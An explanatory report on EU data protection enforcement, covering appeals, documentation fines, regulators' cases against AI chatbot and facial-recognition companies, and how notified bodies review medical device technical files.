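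Appeals then add years. Companies challenged all 26 of Romania's infringement decisions and 23% of the Dutch ones. The Commission found that challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, at 39%. Most challenges were on procedural grounds. Courts have also reduced fines. According to DLA Piper, a court in Bonn cut a €9.6 million fine on the telecoms company 1&1 in November 2020 because it was "unreasonably high". Amazon's first appeal against its €746 million fine failed in March 2025, 44 months after the fine, and in January 2026 the company was reportedly considering another.

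Companies can also challenge the EDPB's rulings in the EU courts, and the EDPB was a party to 15 such cases in 2025. In one of them, WhatsApp challenged a binding decision from 2021. The Court of Justice's February 2026 judgment was still about whether WhatsApp could bring the case at all.

### Fault, discretion and the authorities' reply

Two rulings of the Court of Justice have settled when an authority may fine and when it must. The first arose from a case that began in October 2019, when Berlin's authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. A Berlin court stopped the case in 2021 because German law required the authority to tie the offence to a particular person in the company's management.

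In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-807/21, that an authority can fine a company without identifying an individual responsible for the breach, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. This is a low bar, because a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, even if its managers knew nothing about the conduct. The case then went back to the Berlin courts, more than four years after the original fine.

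The second ruling, C-768/21 of September 2024, concerned a savings bank in the German state of Hesse. An employee had looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her and reported the breach, and the state's data protection authority took no further action. The customer wanted the bank fined. The Court held that an authority doesn't have to impose a fine or use any other corrective power when this isn't necessary to fix the problem, for example because the company has already dealt with it. The authority must still investigate the complaint properly.

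The authorities use this discretion widely, and many say that fine counts leave out most of their work, such as reprimands and compliance orders. CMS, a law firm that tracks GDPR fines, says Sweden's authority tends to issue reprimands or warnings before fining anyone. According to EDPB figures for 24 countries, authorities used their corrective powers, which include fines, in about 6,700 decisions in 2022. That is roughly the total number of fines imposed in the GDPR's first five and a half years. Authorities have also settled more than 20,000 complaints by agreement, according to the Commission.

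The reply is partly fair, but 6,700 decisions amount to less than 7% of a year's complaints, and nearly half of them came from Germany. A settlement may also satisfy the person who complained without changing the company's practice for everyone else. Authorities closed ten of noyb's 101 complaints, mostly because the website had stopped using the Google or Meta tool. The visitors got what they needed, but nobody ruled on whether the earlier transfers had been lawful.

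Fines also seem to have more effect on companies. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine on their own company would make its decision-makers favour compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. Noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, but the second figure is still a good reason for authorities to publish the fines they impose.

### Deadlines from April 2027

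The Board sent the Commission a list of procedural problems in October 2022, and the Commission proposed a law in July 2023. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) reports that Parliament and Council adopted it on 26 November 2025. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 entered into force in January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

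New EU procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases add deadlines for the stage before the draft decision. Under the agreed text, as summarised in Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*, an authority must complete an investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Where the authorities can use a simpler form of cooperation, the limit is 12 months. All countries will apply the same test for whether a complaint is admissible. Companies and complainants will have a right to be heard and to receive provisional findings, which should remove some of the procedural grounds for appeal.

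The deadlines won't clear the existing backlog. According to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, they apply only to cross-border cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, and the law doesn't cover purely domestic cases. A complaint against a local employer or shop, or a cross-border case that is already open, will therefore take as long as the national authority needs.

The limits also allow long investigations. Measured from the opening of the inquiry, the Twitter investigation would have exceeded the 15-month limit by only one month, and would have finished well within an extended limit. The investigation in an ordinary case opened in April 2027 can run until July 2028, and in a complex case until July 2029. Objections, a dispute before the Board and an appeal could then follow.

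## Which GDPR fines were for documents, and who paid them?

Most of the billions in GDPR fines had little to do with documents. Roughly one published fine in twenty cites a duty to keep them, and very few are solely for a missing document. These fines are typically a few thousand or tens of thousands of euros. Large companies have paid more, but in the clearest example, Meta, documentation failures accounted for about 1% of the fine. These figures are estimates, because many decisions are never published and the main database has no category for most documentation duties.

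### How many fines cite a documentation duty

The best public source is the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database that CMS maintains. In June 2026 it held 3,195 entries, with fines totalling €6.31 billion. Most entries list the articles that the authority cited, and CMS assigns each fine to one of nine types of violation.

CMS's *Numbers and Figures* sorts fines by type of violation, such as missing legal bases, poor security and weak cooperation with the authority. It has a category for missing processor contracts but none for records of processing or DPIAs. CMS has filed both under "general data processing principles", together with many breaches unrelated to paperwork, so documentation fines have to be counted by the articles infringed.

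Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, publishes a copy of the database called the *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker*. Of its newest 117 complete entries, which run to October 2025, six cite at least one of four provisions: Article 5(2) on accountability, Article 30 on the record of processing, Article 33(5) on the breach register and Article 35 on the DPIA.

| Who paid | Fine | Documentation duty cited |
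|---|---|---|
| La Samaritaine, a Paris department store | €100,000 | Accountability, breach register |
| A private clinic in Rome | €12,000 | Accountability |
| An Italian nursery school | €10,000 | DPIA |
| A Belgian landlord | €9,700 | Accountability |
| An unnamed Czech organisation | €2,000 | Record of processing |
| An unnamed Czech organisation | €400 | Record of processing |

All six fines also cover other breaches. Including fines under Article 28, which requires processor contracts, would raise the count to ten, but authorities also cite that article when a controller picks an unreliable processor or fails to supervise one.

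Six out of 117 is about 5%, which would mean about 160 fines across the whole database. If the 117 entries were a random sample, the true number could plausibly be between 75 and 340. They aren't quite random, because 48 are Czech fines from 2019 to 2023 that CMS added late in a batch, and eight entries name no article. Leaving out the Czech batch barely changes the rate (four out of 69).

The sample contains no fines for documentation alone, but the whole database could still contain up to about 80. At least two entries outside the sample cite only a documentation article, so the total could be anywhere from a handful to several dozen.

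The same pattern appears in the 154 early fines covered by *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020), which cited articles 252 times. Articles 5 and 6, on the general principles and the legal basis, made up 87% of those citations, leaving about 33 for all other articles combined, including the one on DPIAs. The study didn't separate accountability from the other principles in Article 5, so some documentation failures may be counted in the 87%. The later *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) ranks the security duty third and also mentions citations of the DPIA duty.

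All these counts miss many fines. CMS added 440 complete entries to its database in the year to March 2026, while the EDPB counted 2,161 fines for 2025, so the database probably captures a fifth of new fines at best. According to CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026), this is partly because publishing a decision can itself count as a sanction in some countries, which limits what authorities there release. The missing fines are probably small, like the hundreds that Slovakia imposes each year at an average of €865. Fines for incomplete records could plausibly be among them, so the true share of documentation fines may be higher than 5%.

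### Breach records at Twitter and Meta

Twitter's December 2020 fine was entirely for paperwork. A bug dating from November 2014 had made some users' protected accounts public when they changed their email address on an Android phone. It affected at least 88,726 people in Europe. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021), the inquiry examined only how Twitter had reported and recorded the breach, not the bug itself.

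The report was late because of delays inside the company. An outside contractor told Twitter's American parent about the bug on 29 December 2018, but the parent didn't begin a review until 2 January, which Twitter blamed on the winter holidays. The parent recognised a possible breach on 3 January but forgot to add the data protection officer to the internal ticket. Twitter's Dublin company, the legal controller, heard on 7 January and told the regulator the next day, so it argued that it had met the 72-hour deadline. The Commission disagreed. It found that the Dublin company should have known by 3 January, and that a controller can't excuse its own delay by blaming its processor, in this case the American parent.

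Twitter did have documents about the breach, including reports and internal messages that staff wrote while handling it. The Commission found that these didn't amount to a breach record, individually or together. The main document left out why the news had taken so long to reach Dublin and how the company had judged the risk to users, and the Commission had to question Twitter repeatedly to establish what had happened. Article 33(5) requires a record that lets an authority check that the company followed the breach rules, and a collection of correspondence may not be enough.

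Authorities in other countries wanted the Irish Data Protection Commission to find breaches of the security and accountability rules as well. The European Data Protection Board held that the facts in the draft decision didn't establish those breaches, but it told the Commission to raise the fine. The final fine was $500,000 (about €450,000) for the late report and the poor record together, and the decision doesn't include separate amounts.

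Meta's case four years later does give a breakdown. In September 2018 attackers exploited a flaw in Facebook's video uploader and got into about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* describes two separate inquiries, which ended in December 2024 with fines totalling €251 million:

| Breach | Fine |
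|---|---|
| System not secure by design (Article 25(1)) | €130 million |
| Access to more data than necessary by default (Article 25(2)) | €110 million |
| Incomplete breach report to the authority (Article 33(3)) | €8 million |
| No record of the facts made at the time (Article 33(5)) | €3 million |

All four breaches fall under the GDPR's lower ceiling for fines. The Commission chose to fine the design failures about forty times as heavily as the missing record because it considered them more serious. Still, €3 million is a large sum for one missing record, and the inquiry that dealt only with reporting and record-keeping cost Meta €11 million.

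The breakdown also shows that database totals can be misleading. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* entry puts the whole €251 million fine under poor security and also lists Article 33(5). Adding up the fines that cite that article would overstate the total by €248 million because of this case alone.

### Missing impact assessments in Finland

Finland's authority imposed its first GDPR fines in May 2020, and two of the first four involved a missing DPIA. EDPB's *Finnish DPA imposed three administrative fines for data protection violations* (2020), a reprint of the authority's press release, covers the first of these two cases. Kymen Vesi, a water company, tracked its vehicles and used the location data to monitor staff working hours, among other things. It hadn't carried out a DPIA before the tracking started, and the authority fined it €16,000.

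The *Kymen Vesi Oy* fine may not have been for documentation alone. Its entry in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker cites only Article 35, and the press release mentions only the DPIA. But the Finnish law firm Krogerus (2020) reports that the fine also covered a failure to build privacy into the system by design and by default. If Krogerus is right, the database contains even fewer stand-alone documentation fines than the few it appears to.

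In the same round, the authority examined an unnamed employer that had asked job applicants about their religion, health, family and possible pregnancies. The company's documentation was also deficient, particularly the required documentation of its processing activities, according to the law firm Borenius (2020). The authority fined the company €12,500 for collecting unnecessary data but only reprimanded it for the poor documentation. It treated this fault more mildly than a missing DPIA, for which it was willing to issue a fine. Counts of fines leave out reprimands like this one.

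Taksi Helsinki's €72,000 fine came a week later. The taxi company had installed cameras that recorded sound as well as video, and it later said the sound recordings were a mistake. EDPB's *Finnish DPA imposes administrative fine for several deficiencies in personal data processing* (2020) lists three kinds of processing that lacked a required DPIA: the cameras, the location data, and the profiling and automated decisions in the loyalty scheme. The company also gave passengers too little information, and its other documentation was incomplete. It had to fix all of this as well as pay the fine. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Taksi Helsinki* entry cites Articles 5 and 6 alongside Article 35, so the DPIAs were only part of the case. Both companies could still appeal when the authority announced the fines.

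### A fine for an incomplete record of processing

The clearest example of a fine for documentation alone is also one of the smallest. On 30 April 2025, Luxembourg's authority fined an unnamed company €7,000 because its record of processing was incomplete, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The entry lists only Article 30, specifically the parts that require contact details, the categories of people and data, and deletion deadlines. It doesn't include the reason the authority investigated.

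A €7,000 fine is close to the middle of the database, ranking 1,563rd of 3,042. The average is about €2.28 million, mostly because of a few enormous fines.

### Who pays

Large platforms account for most of the total amount fined. Meta's €251 million fine is the ninth-largest in the database, and the larger ones include Meta's €1.2 billion and TikTok's €530 million. Even if the other six were only €251 million each, these nine would make up more than half of the total. Nine of the ten largest fines now come from Ireland, as CMS notes, because a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2026 and sent the case back to the authority.

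Most of the cases involve smaller organisations. The six documentation fines in the sample total €134,100, an average of about €22,000, including what the companies paid for their other breaches. At this average, 160 such fines would total around €3.6 million, not much more than Meta paid for its missing breach record alone.

That estimate leaves out a few expensive DPIA cases. CMS discusses the fine on the Spanish airport operator Aena, which used facial recognition with an inadequate DPIA, among the few high-value cases in transport and energy. CMS also reports substantial fines on sports organisations and other large associations that used biometric systems without a DPIA or a sufficient legal basis. Fines for DPIA failures seem to be larger when the technology is intrusive and affects many people. By contrast, Kymen Vesi, which tracked its own staff, paid €16,000.

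Finance companies are fined over a different kind of document. In several cases, the company couldn't prove that customers had validly consented to the use of their data. These fines are among the sector's highest, and CMS classifies them as failures of consent, but the missing proof decided the cases. Hospitals and clinics mostly pay fines for poor security, and hotels and restaurants for their cameras.

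Whether public bodies pay fines depends on the country. Nine of the 13 Italian fines in the sample were against public or professional bodies, including the city of Venice, a university and a fire service command, though none of the nine was clearly based on a documentation duty. German law doesn't allow data protection fines on public authorities, so these figures can't include a German ministry that fails to keep a record of processing.

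Spain has published the most fines for seven years running, followed by Italy, Romania and Poland, and its average fine is much lower than in most other countries. Ireland has only 37 fines in the whole database, and Finland 27. None of the 22 Spanish fines in the sample cites any of the four documentation provisions, although three cite the article on processors. Five of the six Romanian fines in the sample cite only the security article.

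*The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* found that country and year were particularly important in explaining the size of a fine. There are too few documentation fines to tell whether the same holds for them, but the national authority's habits do affect whether a missing document leads to a fine, a reprimand or no action.

### What starts a case

Most of the cases whose origin is public did not begin with a document. Twitter and Meta reported their own breaches, and the Irish authority then examined the reports and the records behind them. Kymen Vesi's case started with a complaint about vehicle tracking.

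| Company | Document at fault | Total fine | What started the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Breach record | €450,000 | Its own breach report |
| Meta | Breach record | €251 million | Its own breach report |
| Kymen Vesi | DPIA | €16,000 | A complaint |
| Taksi Helsinki | DPIAs | €72,000 | The authority's own initiative |
| Luxembourg company | Record of processing | €7,000 | Unknown |

According to CMS, complaints are one of the main drivers of enforcement, and many come from employees and from people who asked for their data and didn't get it. CMS also finds that authorities increasingly respond to a cyberattack or data leak by assessing the company's security and accountability as a whole. A company with poor records is therefore most exposed to enforcement just after another problem, such as a complaint or data leak.

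Taksi Helsinki is the exception. The authority opened that investigation itself in November 2019, a few months after the company changed its cameras. But it was investigating the company's data use in general when it found the missing DPIAs.

None of these cases is known to have come from a sweep, in which an authority checks many companies for a particular document without waiting for a complaint. The closest EU equivalent is the Board's Coordinated Enforcement Framework, under which national authorities examine the same subject in the same year. The 2026 subject is transparency, meaning what organisations tell people about how their data is used. CMS expects this to bring more attention to privacy notices and related documentation in healthcare. Authorities can read privacy notices online but have to ask for records of processing. Many already struggle to find time for investigations on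 their own initiative, so routine checks of internal records look unlikely to become common.

### Why a missing record costs less than unlawful data use

In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte electronique judiciaire)* (C-60/22), decided in May 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how serious a missing record is. Germany's migration office had rejected an asylum application on the basis of an electronic file about the applicant. When he challenged the decision in court in Wiesbaden, the judges asked the office for its record of processing, and the office didn't produce a complete one. It also lacked the agreement that Article 26 requires of joint controllers, setting out who was responsible for the data when the file went to the court through a shared electronic mailbox.

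The Wiesbaden court thought that if the missing documents made the processing unlawful, the applicant could demand that the office erase his data, and the court might have to ignore the file and annul the decision. It also pointed out that the German rule on public bodies prevented anyone from fining the office, and it feared that the breach would have no real consequence without a right to erasure.

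The Court of Justice held that a missing record doesn't make the processing unlawful in this sense. It relied mainly on the structure of the GDPR. Article 6 lists all the grounds that make data use lawful, such as consent or a legal obligation, and keeping a record isn't one of them. The duty to keep one is in a separate chapter of general obligations, which carry a lower maximum fine because the legislature considered breaches of them less serious. The Court added that a missing record doesn't by itself show that anyone's fundamental right to data protection has been infringed.

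A company whose only violation is a missing record therefore faces the lower maximum fine, and the missing record does not give the people concerned a right to have their data erased. The authority can still use its other powers.

Documents still matter after the ruling because the controller bears the burden of proof. Suppose the freight company that uses Tamis has no record of processing but can show from contracts and internal memos why it may lawfully screen applicants. Its maximum fine is €40 million. If it can't prove any legal basis, the authority can treat the screening itself as unlawful. The maximum then doubles to €80 million, and rejected applicants can demand that the company delete their data.

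Accountability also carries the higher maximum fine, because it is part of Article 5. An authority that finds an organisation generally unable to prove compliance, rather than missing one inventory, can cite that article and start from the higher maximum. That may partly explain why accountability appears in three of the six fines in the sample. But all three were small, and none relied on accountability alone.

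### How many firms will still need a record

The EU is raising the employee limit for the record-keeping exemption to 1,000, but newly eligible companies must also have either a turnover of up to €200 million or a balance sheet of up to €172 million. In mid-2026, IAPP expected the change to enter into force that summer.

The exemption covers less than the headline number suggests. It leaves out high-risk processing, so a firm that needs a DPIA for an activity must still keep a record of that activity. Firms that must appoint a data protection officer also have to keep a record, unless the processing is incidental to their main business and unlikely to be high-risk. Public authorities are not exempt. IAPP's Isabelle Roccia expects almost no practical change, because firms still have to work out which activities are high-risk and many will keep a record anyway to know what data they hold.

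The new exemption would have prevented very few of the known fines. It doesn't change the rules on the breach register, the DPIA or accountability, so Twitter, Meta and the two Finnish companies would have faced the same charges. Only three of the fines above involved Article 30, for €7,000, €2,000 and €400, and the two Czech ones also covered other breaches. The Luxembourg company might avoid a fine today if it is small enough and does nothing risky with the data.

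## What happened when data protection authorities examined AI systems?

Data protection authorities began fining users of AI systems in 2019, five years before the AI Act became law. Most of the inquiries followed a press report or a complaint. The authorities often found the risk assessment missing, late or inadequate, and the documents helped them prove other breaches. The biggest fines have achieved the least so far, because a court annulled OpenAI's and the American facial recognition company Clearview AI hasn't paid its own.

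### A school, a bank and delivery riders

Sweden's first GDPR fine concerned a school in Skellefteå that had used facial recognition for three weeks to take the attendance of 22 pupils. The data protection authority opened an inquiry after press reports and fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (just under €20,000) in August 2019. The school's risk assessment was not thorough enough, and the school should have consulted the authority before starting. It had also relied on the pupils' consent, although they were hardly free to refuse.

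Budapest Bank had also assessed the risks of its software, which analysed recordings of customer service calls for signs of emotion so that staff could decide which unhappy customers to call back. The bank rated this as high-risk in its DPIA but offered no real remedy. Hungary's authority fined it 250 million forints (about €700,000) in 2022. *Osservatorio* (2026), an Italian legal digest, lists a case about a similar tool, an add-on for the messaging platforms Slack and Teams that detects workers' emotions and stress.

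Italy's authority, the Garante, fined two food delivery companies in the summer of 2021. Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, received a €2.6 million fine, according to Garante Privacy's *Press Room*. Deliveroo's Italian company received a €2.5 million fine a few weeks later. Both companies used algorithms to manage riders and distribute work. Neither had carried out a DPIA, and both kept incomplete records of processing. These are the closest cases to Tamis, the CV-screening tool, because the software affected people's access to work.

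### OpenAI wrote its risk assessment after the launch

The Garante's case against OpenAI began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The Garante read about the bug in the press, opened an inquiry and, on 30 March, banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

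Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, describes two rounds of requests for documents, both after the ban. In April 2023 the authority asked how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened on 20 March. In October it sent follow-up questions. OpenAI supplied a DPIA with its first answer and a legitimate interest assessment with its second. In a legitimate interest assessment, a company weighs its own interests against those of the people whose data it wants to use without their consent.

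OpenAI trained the model underlying ChatGPT before launching the service on 30 November 2022. The first draft of its DPIA was dated 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after the launch, and its legitimate interest assessment had no date. The Garante therefore concluded that OpenAI couldn't prove it had chosen a legal basis for the training before starting to train the model.

OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and hadn't expected it to become a mass consumer product. It argued that the GDPR, including the duty to write such an assessment, applied only once people in the EU began using ChatGPT as a service. It said that it and its outside lawyers had started on the paperwork on 11 January 2023, which was six weeks after the launch.

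In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The fine covered five charges:

- OpenAI hadn't reported the data breach to the Garante. It had reported it to the Irish authority, expecting Ireland to pass the information on.
- It couldn't prove a legal basis for training.
- Its privacy notice was inadequate, and gave people who didn't use ChatGPT no information about the use of their data for training.
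- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It hadn't properly carried out an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

Only the second charge depended on the internal documents. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and, according to SecurityWeek, said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. That implies revenue of less than €1 million.

### Replika, Character.AI and the value of a date

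The same fault was part of the case against Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante again acted on press reports, along with some checks of its own, and banned the service from using Italians' data on 2 February 2023. Two months later it asked for the DPIA, among other things, and Luka sent an undated, unsigned copy.

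Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) accepted that this document distinguished the two uses of data, running the chatbot and developing the model, and gave a legal basis for each. But the document was undated, so it couldn't prove that Luka had settled these questions before the ban. The DPIA also relied on legitimate interest for developing the model without weighing that interest against the users' interests. Luka sent no defence when the Garante notified it of the charges in February 2024. Garante Privacy's *AI* press release announced a €5 million fine. Luka has challenged the decision in court. The Garante left the lawfulness of the training itself to a separate inquiry.

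The Garante did not charge the company in either decision with breaching Article 35, which requires the DPIA. It used the DPIAs as evidence on whether the company had identified a legal basis, so a late or undated assessment can expose a company to the GDPR's higher maximum fine. The freight company that uses Tamis would need to be able to prove that it finished its DPIA before it screened its first applicant.

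In a more recent Italian case, the Garante did charge a DPIA breach directly. It opened an inquiry in November 2024 into Character Technologies, whose Character.AI lets users chat with virtual characters, and fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026, about 1% of OpenAI's fine. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) lists Article 35(1) and accountability among the breaches, along with transparency duties and Article 27, which requires many companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. According to Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures*, the authority also wanted the company to strengthen its protections for minors.

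An assessment can also go out of date. In February 2026 the Garante inspected an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, after media reports about the use of workers' data. Garante Privacy (2026) records that Amazon was using a platform introduced after its DPIA of April 2022, and that it couldn't give the exact date. Whether or not the platform counts as AI, the same question arises for any system that changes after its owner has assessed it. On 24 February, twelve days after the inspection ended, the Garante announced an order for Amazon to stop recording the workers' data.

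### Temporary bans were faster than fines

The Garante has temporarily banned several AI services. Such a ban usually lasts until the company meets certain conditions. The last column of the table shows the time from the ban to the fine or, for Character.AI, from the opening of the inquiry.

| Service | Ban | Fine | Months to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2 February 2023 | €5 million, April 2025 | 26 |
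| ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | €15 million, November 2024 (annulled) | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | None announced by July 2026 | – |
| Clothoff | October 2025 | None announced by July 2026 | – |
| Character.AI | None | €158,000, July 2026 | 20 |

The ban on ChatGPT led to changes within a month. On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published information about training, given European users a form to object to training, and begun asking for users' ages. The fine came a year and a half later, in a decision that required a second information campaign but mostly concerned conduct that had already ended.

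Luka promptly blocked Replika in Italy. In June 2023 the Garante suspended that ban too, on conditions that included an age check and a plan for keeping minors out. Luka added an age check, but when the Garante tested the service again before its 2025 decision, it found that users could change their date of birth after registering without any further check. Users who had failed the age check could also get in by opening a private browser window and entering a new email address, even one that didn't exist.

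The case of DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, is the only one of these in which a poor answer to a request for information led directly to the sanction. The Garante wrote to the companies behind it on 28 January 2025, after a surge in Italian downloads. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The DeepSeek case and the risks to personal data*, it asked which data DeepSeek collected and from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, where it kept the data, and what it told users. The companies had 20 days to answer, but replied almost at once that they didn't operate in Italy and that EU data protection law didn't apply to them. The Garante banned the chatbot on 30 January. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) describes this as the first ban by a Western authority.

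That ban was fast but incomplete. Dataconomy's *The first stone* (2025) reported the next day that the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but some people who had already installed it still got answers. A ban works best on a company that wants to stay in the market, as OpenAI did, whereas DeepSeek had denied operating in Italy. The operator of Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people, is based in the British Virgin Islands, according to Garante Privacy (2026), and has even less reason to negotiate.

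### Why a court annulled OpenAI's fine

OpenAI asked a Rome court to annul the fine on ten grounds, and the court annulled it on the first alone. The company had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, days after the bug, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already notified OpenAI of the charges by then, but did not reach its decision until nearly nine months later.

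The dispute was about which authority should handle a case when the company acquires a lead authority partway through. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion 8/2019, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante argued that this covers only continuing breaches, which it had referred to Ireland. It kept the breaches that ended before February 2024.

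On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that distinction. The Board had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing breaches, which didn't exclude other breaches. The court also objected that the Garante's reading would force a judge to examine the breaches in detail to find out which authority was competent, and could split one case between two countries. Other national authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, so it remains undecided whether a legitimate interest assessment written after the launch is good enough.

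PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this a structural weakness in European enforcement. The criticism is persuasive because a company under investigation can now move the case by opening an office in another EU country before the decision. But opening that office also gives the new lead authority an entity within its own borders to fine, which the Garante never had with OpenAI.

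Luka had made a similar argument in 2023, claiming that its Dutch staff helped make decisions about the data. It never named a Dutch company or produced a registration document, and the Garante dismissed the claim. With better proof, Luka might have moved its case to the Netherlands.

National authorities can still impose temporary bans after the judgment. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any of them act urgently to protect people in its own country, for up to three months, even when another authority leads the case. Italy could therefore ban ChatGPT again in an emergency, but Ireland would normally have to issue any fine for ChatGPT's use of data across the EU.

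### Ireland's inquiries into Grok

Ireland also leads on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. On 17 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok and published on X without consent.

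The second inquiry has covered the DPIA requirement from the start. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026) lists Article 35 among the four provisions under review, along with the general principles, the legal basis and data protection by design. The images prompted the inquiry, and the DPIA, if X wrote one, should show whether the company foresaw them. At the pace of its Twitter and TikTok cases, the Irish authority would decide on the images between early 2028 and late 2029.

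### Collecting fines from companies outside the EU

OpenAI never had to pay the Garante's €15 million fine. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, and the court released the guarantee when it annulled the decision. Whether Luka has to pay its €5 million fine depends on its court challenge. Character.AI's fine is small enough that paying may be cheaper than a lawsuit, particularly as Italian law lets a company close a case by complying and paying half the fine.

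Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them for matches, has not paid the fines European data protection authorities imposed on it. After the *New York Times* exposed the practice in 2020, campaigners filed complaints in five European countries in May 2021 (Fortune, 2021). In early 2022, Italy fined the company €20 million and banned it from using Italians' biometric data. Greece and France each fined it €20 million that year, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview only partly answered a questionnaire from the French authority, CNIL, and didn't respond to its order to stop, so CNIL also charged it with failing to cooperate. CNIL later demanded a further €5.2 million because Clearview still hadn't complied.

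PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* (2025) puts the total European fines at about €100 million. The company did not contest most of the decisions, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. It appealed only in the United Kingdom, where its case was due to return to a lower tribunal in late 2025. Clearview maintains that it doesn't operate in the EU, and it has no office there, so authorities have no local subsidiary to pursue for the money. The bans have been no more effective, because Clearview offers no consumer app that a store could remove, and it can keep copying photographs from European websites without being in Europe.

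On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers, under a section of Austria's data protection act that makes some GDPR violations a crime. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) presents it as a test of whether prosecution can succeed where fines have had limited success. Unlike the fines, a criminal case could make the executives personally liable, which they may find harder to ignore if they want to travel to Europe.

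## How does a notified body check a technical file?

A notified body reads a manufacturer's documents before the product goes on sale, whereas data protection authorities usually read a company's documents after something has gone wrong. The manufacturer pays for the notified body's review. Suppose Radelle, a 40-person company in Ghent, has developed Fissura, an AI program that marks possible fractures on X-rays for emergency doctors.

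### Which files an outsider reads

The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the manufacturer chooses the class first. Under Rule 11 of Annex VIII, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible damage to someone's health, in class IIb if they could cause serious damage to health or lead to surgery, and in class IIa otherwise. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), written by the MDCG, a group of member state representatives, puts one program for diagnosing cancer in class III.

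A missed fracture can heal badly and need an operation, so Radelle chooses class IIb. If the notified body disagrees and the two can't agree on a class, the Belgian authority decides.

| Class | Example | Files the notified body reads before the first certificate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | None |
| IIa | Hearing aid | At least one per category of devices |
| IIb, not implanted | Ventilator, Fissura | At least one per generic device group |
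| IIb, implanted | Artificial eye lens | Every file, with some exceptions |
| III | Heart valve | Every file |

Makers of class I devices declare compliance themselves. If the device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body also checks it, but only for that aspect. The exceptions for class IIb implants are familiar products such as sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws and plates. BSI (2026), a notified body, reports that new EU rules have lengthened this list.

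The MDCG's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019) explains how notified bodies sample technical files. Sampling is finer in class IIb because it goes by generic device group, a narrow heading in the European list of device types, while class IIa sampling goes by broad category. The notified body reads a sampled file as thoroughly as a class III file. Radelle has only one product, so the notified body will read Fissura's whole file.

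Larger manufacturers have more files that the notified body never checks. After issuing the certificate, the notified body must read at least one file a year, and over the certificate's life it should cover 15% of the devices in each category or group. If a manufacturer has 40 class IIa devices, split evenly between two categories, the notified body reads two files before certification and six more over five years, so 32 of the 40 files may go unread. The 2019 guidance allowed a fraction as low as 5% in the first certification cycle. According to QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*, the December 2024 revision changed only the footnote that set this fraction.

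The notified body chooses the sample and must record its reasons. It normally gives priority to new technology, so an AI product in a large range is more likely than most to have its file read.

### Application, contract and cost

Radelle can choose any notified body whose designation covers its type of device, but it can apply to only one at a time. It must also disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another notified body refused, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient reviewer.

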